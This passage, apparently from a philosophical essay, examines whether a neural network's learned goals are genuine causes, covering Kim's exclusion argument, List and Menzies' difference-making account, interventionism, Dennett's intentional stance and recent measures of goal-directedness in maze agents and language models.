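This suits someone studying a single network, who can test the goal's effects by changing the state that plays the role, but it gives up the idea that a goal is a property differently built agents can share. In his later work, Kim held that there is no such property, only a concept that applies to different physical states in different creatures.

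Critics have found this awkward for Kim. He had objected to Davidson that if a mental event is a physical event under another description, it may still have its effects only because of its physical properties. Fleecy pink slippers, for example, keep feet warm because they are fleecy, not because they are pink. The same objection could apply to Kim if "seeking the cheese" is only a concept that we apply to a hardware state. He can reply that, unlike "pink", this concept applies to the state because of what the state does. But then the claim that cheese-seeking turned the agent towards the cheese risks being trivial. It becomes informative when the same state also explains other things, such as what the agent does in mazes nobody has tried.

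### Whether causation drains away

Very little in Kim's argument is specific to minds. If the hardware excludes the goal because the hardware is sufficient for the turn, then by the same reasoning voltages should exclude activations, and the motions of electrons should exclude voltages. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether the argument makes all causation above fundamental physics an illusion. If physics has no fundamental level, as may be the case, each level would lose its causal powers to the one below, and nothing would cause anything.

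Kim (2003) replied to Block in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation*. In 1997, he had already tried to limit exclusion to properties of the same object. A person's pain and the neural property that realises it both belong to the person, so they compete as causes. A table's weight belongs to the table, but the weights of its top and pedestal belong to those parts. A 10 kg table makes a scale read 10 kg, which neither its 6 kg top nor its 4 kg pedestal could do alone, so the weights of the parts do not exclude the weight of the table.

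The table's parts together make the scale read 10 kg. If the table's weight were a further cause on top of theirs, one might expect the scale to read 20 kg. The same problem arises in a chip that stores an activation of 0.7 in 32 bits. No single bit has the value 0.7, so no single bit excludes the activation as a cause, but the 32 bits together are enough to produce all of the activation's effects.

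Kim's better reply is to appeal to identity again. The table's weight just is the combined weight of its parts in their arrangement, and the activation just is the state of those 32 bits. If there is only one property, its powers can't drain to another. Block objects that higher-level things can have different compositions, as activations can, since another chip may use 16 bits or a different code. Kim would have to say that the activation is one physical property on this chip and a different physical property on the other.

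This does stop the drainage, and Block's objection does not refute Kim, because Kim's solution already denies that the levels are distinct. The objection is more serious for someone who accepts exclusion and also believes in distinct levels. But Kim's reply also gives activations and goals the same standing. Both are higher-level descriptions of hardware, and local identity would preserve the effects of either. The exclusion argument therefore does not support the common view that activations really do things in a network while its goals are just a manner of speaking. A particular network may well have no state that plays the role of a goal, but researchers would have to establish that by examining the network.

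### Production and dependence

Kim thought of a cause as something that "produces, or generates, or brings about its effects", which philosophers often explain as a transfer of energy or momentum. The exclusion argument is most persuasive on this view of causation, because the chip's circuits supply all the energy that goes into the turn and a goal adds none.

The production view of causation fits computers badly, though. In a transistor, the gate voltage lets current flow, but the power supply drives it, so a strict production view would credit the power supply with much of what engineers attribute to signals. The view also rules out causation by absence. A unit whose activation is zero can determine the agent's move, because a different value would have changed the result, yet a zero transfers nothing. Barry Loewer argues that productive causation has no place in contemporary physics either.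 If he is right, the version of the exclusion argument that seems most compelling depends on a kind of cause that physicists may not recognise.

The main alternative is that an effect depends on its cause, meaning that it would not have happened without the cause. If the agent would not have turned left had it not been seeking the cheese, then the goal is a cause of the turn, even if the turn also has a sufficient cause in the hardware. Corry (2013) notes in *Emerging from the Causal Drain* that critics of Kim have relied heavily on this point, since Kim's argument doesn't seem to apply to causation understood as counterfactual dependence.

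Bennett thinks that people who defend goals by changing the concept of causation expect too much from the change. Any acceptable theory of dependence has to allow for cases such as firing squads, in which an effect really is overdetermined. Changing the concept therefore cannot show by itself that a goal and its realiser are a different kind of case, and one still has to explain how the two are related. Her test does this on either concept of causation, provided that the physical facts necessitate the goal.

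So on a production view, goals are excluded unless they are identical to their realisers, and the same holds for activations. On a dependence view, whether a goal causes anything is settled by what the agent would have done without it, and the answer can differ between networks. Kim objected that dependence is too weak to establish causation. If a knife had cast no shadow, there would have been no gash, but the shadow did not cause the gash. The usual test is to remove the shadow but keep the knife, for instance by changing the lighting, and see that the gash still appears. This test is harder to run on a goal because, by supervenience, nobody can remove the goal without changing its realiser.

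## Causes as difference-makers, and what follows for a model's goals

Removing a goal requires changing its realiser, but one can often change the realiser and keep the goal. Several defenders of higher-level causes rely on this asymmetry, and many of them start with Stephen Yablo's 1992 example of a pigeon.

Yablo proposed that a cause must be proportional to its effect, meaning that it is specific enough to bring the effect about but no more specific than necessary. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie has been trained to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a crimson disc and she pecks. By Kim's exclusion principle, the disc's redness did nothing, because its being crimson guarantees that it is red and is sufficient for the peck. Yablo took redness to be the cause instead, because Sophie would also have pecked at a scarlet disc, and naming crimson as the cause wrongly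 suggests that she would have ignored it. Red is proportional to the peck, whereas crimson is too specific and coloured is not specific enough.

If having one exact set of parameters is a specific way of seeking the cheese, as being crimson is a specific way of being red, then the goal caused the maze agent's turn and the exact parameters did not.

### Two conditions for making a difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turned Yablo's idea into a theory from which they could prove results. On their account, a property C causes E when both of these are true:

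$$C\mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow}E\qquad\qquad\neg C\mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow}\neg E$$

The arrow stands for "would", so the two conditions are that E would be present if C were present, and that E would be absent if C were absent. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more but at no smaller dose, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have worked. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because the patient could have taken 200 mg and recovered. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

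List and Menzies adapt David Lewis's method for deciding whether such "would" claims are true. It arranges possible worlds, which are all the ways things could have gone, in nested spheres around the actual world, with the most similar ones nearest the centre. "If C were present, E would be" is true when E is present in all the closest worlds where C is present, which are those in the smallest sphere that contains any. Lewis put the actual world alone in the innermost sphere. The first condition then holds whenever C and E both occur, so it could never rule out a cause for being too unspecific. List and Menzies therefore let the innermost sphere also contain worlds that differ from ours only in ways that don't matter.

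Their main example comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, which recorded from individual neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach for a target. From these recordings, the laboratory's program predicted with 67.5 per cent accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Very different sequences of firing can give the same average firing rate, so many exact neural states can realise one intention. If the neurons had fired in a slightly different sequence, the monkey would presumably still have had the intention and still have reached. Under the two conditions, the intention caused the reach and the exact firing pattern did not. List and Menzies treat the link between intention and reach as exact here, though the recordings showed a looser one.

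Kim replies that by causation he means production. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means that one event is reliably sufficient for another, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill would count as producing his failure to get pregnant.

### When one level excludes the other

Suppose an agent seeks the cheese (G) and turns left at a certain junction (L). Its exact parameters (W) realise G. List and Menzies restate the exclusion principle in terms of difference-making. In this case, the principle is that G and W never both make a difference to L. List and Menzies prove that the restated principle is true of some systems and false of others.

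Both G and W are causes of L if and only if three things hold:

- L occurs in all the closest worlds where G is present;
- L does not occur in any of the closest worlds where G is absent;
- L does not occur in any of the closest worlds without W that still have G.

The higher-level cause G excludes the lower-level cause W (downwards exclusion) if and only if G makes a difference to the effect L and L occurs in at least some of the closest worlds without W that still have G.

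The lower-level cause excludes the higher-level one, which they call upwards exclusion, if and only if W makes a difference to L and at least one of the following is true:

- L fails to occur in some of the closest G-worlds, and these worlds lack W;
- L occurs in some of the closest worlds without G, and these lie further out than the smallest sphere containing a world without W.

Suppose a pigeon pecks only at crimson things, and she pecks at a crimson disc. If the disc had been scarlet, it would still have been red, but she would have ignored it. So the disc's being crimson caused the peck, and its being red did not. This is a case of upwards exclusion, in which a more specific property rules out a more general one as the cause.

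List and Menzies call the relation between a goal G and a behaviour L realisation-insensitive if L would still occur in some of the closest cases in which something other than G's actual realiser, W, realises G. They call it realisation-sensitive if L would occur in none of those cases. So if a goal makes a difference to behaviour and the relation is realisation-insensitive, the goal's exact realiser does not make a difference to that behaviour.

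List and Menzies think people usually expect a higher-level cause to still have its effect if its physical realisation changes slightly. They support this with a contrast from Lewis. Shooting someone at point-blank range would kill them under almost any variation in the circumstances. But suppose Lewis writes a reference that wins one candidate a job, and the disappointed rival moves to a distant city and marries there, and one of her descendants later dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have lived or died, but hardly anyone would say the letter caused the death, because so many small changes would have prevented this sequence of events. List and Menzies suggest that scientists usually expect higher-level causes to be similarly robust to changes in their physical realisation. If so, downwards exclusion is common.

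### The conditions applied to the maze agent

Suppose the cheese is to the left of a junction and the corner is to the right, and the agent would have turned right if it had not been seeking the cheese. Whether the agent's goal caused it to turn left then depends on what the closest versions of the agent with different parameters would do.

| Closest versions with other parameters | Is the goal a cause of the turn? | Are the exact parameters? |
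|---|---|---|
| Still seek the cheese and turn left | Yes | No |
| Still seek the cheese but turn right, and are inside the innermost sphere | No | Yes |
| Still seek the cheese but turn right, and are outside the innermost sphere | Yes | Yes |
| No longer seek the cheese, and turn right | Yes | Yes |

If a slight change of parameters stops the agent from going to the cheese but leaves its goal intact, the goal is ruled out as a cause only if the altered versions count as being as close to the actual agent as any version can be. Otherwise, both the goal and the parameters are causes.

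The middle rows also assume that an agent can have a goal and fail to act on it. That makes sense if the goal is a state inside the network, because a fault downstream could stop that state from affecting the agent's moves. If having the goal just means reliably going to the cheese, the agent could still fail to do so at one junction, but a change that stopped it from seeking cheese altogether would also remove the goal.

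The top row is easy to satisfy for the exact parameters. A network's outputs vary continuously with its parameters, so a small enough change cannot alter the preferred move unless two moves were nearly tied. Changing the last stored digit of a single parameter would almost certainly not change the turn. The exact parameters are therefore a poor candidate for the cause of anything as coarse as a left turn, whether or not the network has a goal.

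A reductionist can offer a better candidate: the property of having parameters *anywhere* in the range that yields a left turn on this picture. That property is proportional to this turn. But each new junction needs a different range, whereas a single goal could make the difference at all of them. Experiments are needed to find out whether one does so in a given network. The agent that Mini and colleagues studied did not always choose the cheese, so the goal of reaching it may make the difference in many mazes, but "it seeks the cheese" needs qualifying as a general account of that agent.

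Whether seeking the cheese makes a difference also depends on the maze. Suppose the cheese and the corner both lie to the left. An agent that had stopped seeking the cheese might still turn left to reach the corner, in which case the second condition fails and seeking the cheese made no difference to the turn. The original agent's training mazes were all like this, so the property that made the difference in them may have been the broader one of heading for whatever was in the top right.

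Whether a higher-level property excludes a lower-level one as a cause can also depend on the effect. In *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, Weslake imagines someone whose intention to dial a phone number causes both the dialling and a trembling hand. With a different neural pattern behind the same intention, the person would still have dialled but would not have trembled. The intention therefore excludes the neural pattern as a cause of the dialling, but both are causes of the trembling. Similarly, any slight change in the maze agent's parameters would probably have shifted the exact probability it gave to turning left. A goal may explain why the agent went left without explaining why that probability was 0.83 rather than 0.84.

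Whether goals have causal power is therefore an empirical question. List and Menzies conclude that one has to apply the exclusion principle system by system. If a system shows some downwards exclusion, non-reductive physicalism is true of at least some of its higher-level properties. If every case is one of upwards exclusion, non-reductive physicalism is false of that system, since none of its higher-level properties cause anything. In other systems, the results leave both reduction and non-reduction open. Two networks with the same training score could differ in this respect. One might still go to the cheese after any small change to its parameters, and the other after only a few such changes. To find out, a researcher could make many slightly altered copies of each network and run them in the same mazes, but would still have to decide which alterations count as slight. Rounding the parameters,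 as developers often do to save memory, is one reasonable choice because a deployed network may actually undergo it.

### Goals as control variables

One of the two philosophers has since applied the idea to AI. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025, *Synthese*) proposes three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative courses of action to choose from. And it must have causal control, meaning that those states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

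List explains causal control with the same pair of "would" conditions and also in terms of control variables, which are quantities whose changes systematically change something else of interest. For example, when a person raises an arm to vote, the intention to vote "yes" varies systematically with the raised arm, while any exact brain state is too fine-grained to do so. For an AI system, List says, we must ask whether the control variables for its actions are always at the level of the algorithm or sometimes at the higher level of representations and goals. If they are sometimes at the higher level, the system can be said to have causal control over its actions.

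List says explicitly that he aims to set out these criteria, not to settle whether any current system has free will. He thinks there are good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, because he takes the value of explaining them that way as evidence of real agency. He does not attribute free will to a chess computer or a thermostat, because we can explain either of them perfectly well without mentioning choices.

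A chess computer can have causal control without meeting List's other requirements for free will. Its program scores the possible moves with an objective function and picks the best. If someone rewrote that function to reward losing pieces, the computer would play differently, but if someone ran the original function on another chip, it would play the same way. By the two conditions, its objective is a realisation-insensitive cause of its moves. List denies that the computer has free will because one can describe it as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next, although he notes in passing that this description may not remove the objective if one needs the objective to state the rule. Someone who wants to know whether a network's goal has effects can therefore use List's account of causal control without addressing free will.

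List asks whether it is "better" to cite high-level states, meaning more accurate, more informative or more economical. This wording does conflate being better to cite with making a difference, since a goal could be the most economical way to predict a system's moves without being what makes the difference to them. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate looked like an objective but did not hold the agent back, and only the counterfactual conditions rule out such cases.

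### Intervening on a goal that cannot vary alone

To test whether something is a control variable, one changes it and watches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the underlying idea as common sense: if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should be a way of changing E. James Woodward developed this into a precise theory, known as interventionism, in a 2003 book. According to that theory, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other variable in the set stays fixed. The intervention itself must satisfy four requirements:

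1. It causes X to change.
2. It overrides X's other causes.
3. It affects Y only by way of X.
4. It is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route that bypasses X.

A familiar way to try to meet these conditions is to toss a coin to decide which patients get a drug. The toss overrides the doctor's preferences and doesn't depend on the patients' ages, so a difference in recovery is probably due to the drug.

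Many non-reductive physicalists hoped that this theory would protect higher-level causes. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that it rules them out. Let P be the physical basis of the goal G. P causes the left turn, by the closure of physics. G supervenes on P, and supervenience is not a causal relation, so P's route to the turn does not pass through G. An intervention on G would therefore have to be independent of P. But G cannot change unless P changes, so no such intervention is possible. Woodward's 2003 definitions require that it be possible to intervene on a cause, so the goal does not cause the turn.

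Baumgartner does not believe this conclusion. He thinks science should settle which higher-level causes exist, and he takes the argument to show that one of its premises must be rejected. One could reduce G to P, as Kim does, so that P is no longer a separate cause for the intervention to avoid. One could also weaken interventionism, and Baumgartner examines two ways to do so.

The first option is to apply the theory only where interventions are possible. The argument against goals then fails, but the theory doesn't apply to them, since nobody can intervene on a goal in the required sense. The second option is to make an exception for supervenience, so that an intervention on G may change P as well. This allows tests, but if the agent then turns right, the change in P might have been the only cause, or P and G might both have been causes. Baumgartner points out that every experiment of this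 kind would have the same ambiguity, so counting the result as evidence that G is a cause begs the question.

The difficulty comes from an assumption called independent fixability, which says that each variable in a causal model can be set to any of its values, however the others are set. McDonnell's *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* quotes Woodward calling this assumption standard. A model that contains both a goal and its realiser violates it. In 2015 Woodward revised the definition of an intervention for models whose variables are connected in this way.

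Woodward's *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) argues that exclusion arguments hold the wrong things fixed. His *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) rejects the demand that an intervention on a higher-level variable leave its realiser unchanged. On his view, the intervention makes compatible changes to both at once, and the realiser is not a confounder. Age could confound a drug trial because older patients might happen to get the drug more often, but a better trial could separate age from treatment, whereas no experiment could separate a goal from whatever realises it. Researchers who copy activations from one run of a network into another also change a high-level variable and its realiser together.

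This is a reasonable account of what experimenters do, but Baumgartner's ambiguity remains. No intervention could distinguish a world in which the goal and its realiser both cause the turn from one in which only the realiser does. An interventionist might reply that the two worlds therefore don't really differ, since Woodward's slogan is that there is no causal difference without a difference in what one can manipulate. Baumgartner uses the slogan against the weakened theory, because the non-reductive physicalist also thinks that the two worlds differ. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) still count the exclusion argument among the most prominent objections to mental causation.

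Experiments on a network can still answer the narrower question of whether its behaviour follows its goal across different physical realisations. Researchers can change the parameters in ways that keep the goal and in ways that remove it. If the agent turns left in every copy that keeps the goal and right in every copy that loses it, the turn follows the goal. An epiphenomenalist could accept this result and say that some physical feature shared by the copies that keep the goal caused the left turn. But that feature would then be present whenever the goal was, and it would be hard to say what a developer who could control the feature would lack.

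One way of removing the cheese-seeking might leave an agent that heads for the corner, while another might leave one that wanders. There would then be no single answer to what the agent would do if it stopped seeking the cheese, so the goal would be a poor control variable for that network. Testing several ways of removing the goal is therefore more informative than testing one.

### Whether causes have to be proportional

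If downwards exclusion applies to the goal and the exact parameters, then the parameters did not cause the turn, although anyone could calculate the turn from them and the input picture. Weslake objects that List and Menzies must therefore deny that every event with a cause has a physical cause. They can still say that every such event has a sufficient physical *condition*, but Weslake finds it very plausible that a causally sufficient condition is a cause.

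McDonnell argues that a strict proportionality requirement would make many everyday claims false. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but another poison would also have killed him, so under this requirement poison caused his death and hemlock did not. List and Menzies could reply that this follows only if he would have drunk another poison in the closest worlds without hemlock. McDonnell answers that the pigeon story raises the same question. Nobody has said where the crimson disc came from, so the story leaves open whether a scarlet one would have taken its place. Weslake adds that people judge the pigeon case the same way whether or not we stipulate that a scarlet disc would have replaced the crimson one, which suggests that their judgement never depended on it.

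In McDonnell's other main example, a standard one, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, and Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't. Almost everyone agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window, but it fails the second condition because the window would have broken anyway. A *child's* throw passes, because the window would not have broken if neither child had thrown. Trained networks could easily contain similar arrangements. If cheese-seeking turned the agent left, and a dormant tendency to seek the corner would otherwise have done so, cheese-seeking would not count as a cause under the two conditions. List and Menzies set such backup cases aside for simplicity, and an experimenter can exclude them at a single junction by choosing mazes where the goals conflict. But a network might still have backup circuits for the *same* goal, and then removing one circuit and seeing no change would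 not show that it had been inactive.

Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, found a case in which List and Menzies's conditions fail to exclude a realiser that they should exclude. Scientists put one crimson disc and one blue disc in a box, draw one at random, and show it to Sophie. It is crimson and she pecks. If the disc hadn't been crimson, it would have been blue and she would not have pecked. Crimson therefore meets both conditions, but only because the other disc in the box was blue. The same could happen with software. Suppose a company has two finished maze agents on file, a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker, and runs the cheese-seeker, which turns left. If the company hadn't run an agent with exactly those parameters, it would have run the corner-seeker, which would have turned right. The exact parameters then count as a cause of the left turn, but only because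 the other agent on file was a corner-seeker.

Jäger also objects to the enlarged innermost sphere. Whether a higher-level property still counts as a cause can depend on how far that sphere extends, as the middle rows of the table show, but List and Menzies say little about what fixes its size beyond context and the practices of each science. Ordinary usage also does not seem to support including worlds other than the actual one. If Anna bets that the light would come on if she flicked the switch, then flicks it and the light comes on, she wins the bet even if the bulb was loose and the light very nearly stayed off.

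His own account, adapted from Yablo, avoids both problems. One event x is *required* for an effect y if, for every event z that x guarantees,

$$(\neg x\land z)\mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow}\neg y$$

where he leaves out artificial "or" combinations among the z's. And x is *enough* for y if no more specific event, one that guarantees x, is required for y. A proportional cause is both required and enough. Crimson fails because a disc that was red but not crimson would still have got a peck, whatever else was in the box. The company's exact parameters fail too, because a cheese-seeker with different parameters would also have turned left.

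This account restores exclusion. If a goal and its more specific realiser were both proportional causes, the goal would have to be enough for the effect, so the realiser would not be required and therefore would not be a proportional cause. Higher-level properties can still be causes, but when they are, their realisers are not. The maze agent's goal and its realiser therefore no longer both count as causes. A drawback of the account is that a full cause becomes very detailed. Redness alone isn't enough for a peck, because Sophie must also be able to move and to see the disc. Similarly, seeking the cheese would be one part of the cause of a turn, along with conditions such as the cheese being visible in the picture.

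One can also deny that causes must be proportional to their effects. McDonnell and Weslake both say that proportionality makes an explanation better, so "she pecked because it was red" is the more helpful of two true statements. Woodward also denies that causation requires proportionality, and so rejects downwards exclusion. This suits a realist about learned objectives fairly well, since a goal can be real without being the only cause of a turn. But as McDonnell points out, proportionality can then no longer be used to answer Kim, because his argument is about what causes what, not which explanation is best. A realist would need another reply, such as Bennett's argument that a goal and its realiser do not overdetermine their effect.

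Weslake thinks that examples can largely answer the exclusion argument without any theory of causation. We have good evidence that every event with a cause has a sufficient physical condition, and that properties which supervene on such conditions cause some events. If both are true, a sufficient physical condition does not always exclude the properties that supervene on it from being causes. Kim would accept the examples but say that the higher-level cause in each is identical to a physical one.

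## Objectives as patterns in behaviour

The arguments about whether the maze agent's goal causes anything assumed that the agent has a goal. On one influential view, an agent has a goal if people can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it has one, even if nothing in its parameters looks like a goal.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed this view from the 1970s onwards, described three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designers intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without opening it. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe given what it can observe and what it should want given its needs or purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.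 Someone playing against a chess computer can't trace its circuits, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

List quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism. It holds that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable as having them.

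Treating objectives as patterns in behaviour could mean that everything has goals. For example, one could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still is the best way to do so. Dennett answered that this description adds nothing, because anyone could already predict that the lectern would stay put. He did attribute goals to thermostats, which he treated as a very simple case of the same thing we find in people.

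### When a pattern is real

Goals might be useful for prediction and still be fictions. Dennett responded to this concern in "Real Patterns" (1991), where he proposed that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item. He used pictures of black and white bars in which a program had flipped some dots at random. When the program flips few dots, "bars, except at these places" is much shorter than a dot-by-dot list. When it flips each dot with probability one half, no trace of the bars remains and no description is shorter than the list.

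The same test works for the maze agent. Suppose someone has the layouts of 1,000 mazes, each with one fork, and wants to record which way the agent went. A plain list takes 1,000 bits, one for each left or right. If the agent always went towards the cheese, the rule "towards the cheese" replaces the whole list. If it did so 90 per cent of the time, the record also needs a list of exceptions, which takes about 469 bits if coded efficiently, so the rule still saves more than half. If the agent went towards the cheese half the time, the rule saves nothing.

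On this test, a pattern can be real even if nobody has noticed it. Dennett made a related point by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would foresee each sound and finger movement a stockbroker made while placing an order by telephone. But if they had no concept of an investor, they would miss that many quite different movements would have placed the same order.

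Dennett also accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same data. One might prefer a simple rule with many exceptions, and the other a complicated rule with few. Both could make money by betting on what comes next, and he thought there need not be any deeper fact about which of them had found the agent's real beliefs and desires.

Mini and colleagues studied a good example, an agent that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. At the rates they reported for mazes that forced a choice, the description "it goes to the cheese" saves about 0.14 bits per maze. Their statistical model, which uses three distances, saves about 0.33 bits if its accuracy is treated as a flat success rate. Over 5,000 mazes, the model saves roughly 960 bits more than the simpler description, far more than its few extra coefficients take to write down. Both patterns are real by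 Dennett's test, but the second captures more of the behaviour. Whether to credit the agent with one goal or several may be the kind of choice he had in mind.

However, the result of the test depends on which data one includes. In the original training mazes, where the cheese was always in the corner, "towards the cheese" and "towards the corner" compress the agent's moves equally well. An interpretationist who wants to say that the agent was seeking the corner all along has to include what it would have done in other mazes in the pattern.

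### Explanatory success as evidence

List accepts Dennett's method but not his definition, which he thinks makes agency seem to depend on the observer. He proposes that success in explaining a system as an agent is *evidence* that it is one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it is not the ability itself, and physicists take the success of theories of gravity as evidence that gravity exists.

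List allows that a system may warrant an intentional explanation because it is so complex that other explanations are infeasible in practice. Researchers might later find a manageable account of its circuits. If agency consisted in our needing the intentional stance, the system would then stop being an agent without having changed. On List's view, only our evidence about its agency would have changed.

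The amendment departs less from "Real Patterns", since whether a short description exists doesn't depend on whether anyone needs it. But it requires List to say what the evidence is evidence *for*. He defines a desire as a representation of a target state, or a ranking of possible states. If such a representation has to be a state inside the system, then good predictions could mislead us about whether it is there. For Dennett, a system that was predictable in every circumstance could not turn out to lack the goal.

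### What a language model would want

Philosophers, including Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman in 2025, have begun to ask when we can properly attribute goals to language models. Interpretationism is distinctive in holding that the training score does not determine a model's goals. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text, but that does not mean the finished model wants to predict words. If they then train it to act as an assistant, "it wants to help the user" will probably predict its answers much better than "it wants to predict the next word".

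A model's answers may vary with the user or the wording of the prompt, as List notes in discussing whether such models have beliefs. This is a difficulty for interpretationists, because attributing a desire that appears under one phrasing and vanishes under another does little to shorten a description of the model's behaviour. An interpretationist could attribute the desire only within a single conversation, or deny that the model has it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act, which is more than a strict interpretationist would require.

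In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square, one step at a time. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to how well it did. Heading for the goal square is therefore a fairly robust pattern in the model's behaviour.

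The researchers then added a key to grids with no door to unlock, and the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent).

The model may have a weak desire for keys, or it may want only to reach the goal and sometimes wrongly believe that it will need a key. These two interpretations predict much the same moves, because a desire leads to action only in combination with beliefs. One could try to distinguish them by repeatedly telling the model that the key is useless, but if it then stopped collecting keys, it might be taking this as a hint about what the user wants.

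### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. The formula measures how well we can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it is pursuing a candidate goal, written as a utility function U that assigns a number to each outcome.

Because an agent can pursue a goal badly, they consider every level of success that is possible in the environment. For each level, they construct the policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation) that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids building in assumptions that the goal doesn't support. The measure takes whichever of these model policies best predicts the agent's actual policy π, and subtracts what one would get by guessing at random:

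$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here Π_U is the set of model policies, D is a decision, pa_D is the information available when the agent makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness".

Take a mouse that chooses once between left and right, with cheese on one side. Let U be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model policies then go to the cheese with probability

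$$q=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always gets the cheese. If the real mouse goes to the cheese with probability p, the best prediction sets q equal to p. With logarithms to base 2, the score in bits is

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score |
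|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Always | 1 bit |

For the 90 per cent mouse, the best β is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the scores for 80 per cent and "always" are 0.19 and 0.69 in their units. These scores are also the savings per fork in the maze record above, so for a single choice the measure is Dennett's compression test in another form, except that it leaves out the length of the rule.

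A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the goal predicts its moves perfectly when β is negative. To distinguish avoiding the cheese from seeking it, the paper suggests giving the score a minus sign when β is negative.

When an agent's goal is unknown, one can score its behaviour against many utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent that did its task perfectly in a small grid world, and widened the set of squares that counted as the goal. The agent's score for that goal fell as the set grew, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because it always went to the nearest of the squares and so appeared to be pursuing a narrower goal.

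The score depends heavily on which outcomes the goal can be about. Any agent that follows a fixed rule is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so learning that a language model is highly goal-directed towards the text it produces would tell us little. The score also depends on the situations the agent encounters. Two almost identical agents can have very different scores if an early choice sends them to different parts of the environment.

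Another limitation of this measure is that it compares the behaviour with random behaviour, not with the best explanation that mentions no goal. If the cheese were always on the left, a clockwork mouse that could only turn left would score a full bit, so a high score does not show that a goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanism does. Langosco and colleagues' calculation for the grid paths did include fixed rules of response among the rival explanations, and List's test also requires the intentional explanation to be better than a mechanical one.

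### Willingness and ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might try hard and still find the cheese only 60 per cent of the time, which earns it just 0.03 bits. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted a measure that would not penalise an agent for lacking ability. They compare what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities c:

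$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

R is the return, or total reward, π₀ is a policy that acts at random, and Π_c is the set of policies available to an agent with those capabilities. Suppose random choices build a tower 14 cm high on average, and full use of the agent's abilities would build one of 18 cm. If the agent builds a tower of 17 cm, its score is 3/4. The mouse with the poor sense of smell scores 1 if 60 per cent is the best it can do.

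The hard part is finding out what an agent could have done. The researchers used toy-block tasks that can be divided into smaller tasks. In one, a language model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading was noisy. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors and used them to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured every block as carefully as it did in this test.

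They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

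The scores differed from plain performance. GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so it received a lower score. The ranking of the models was roughly the same across four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting feature of each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

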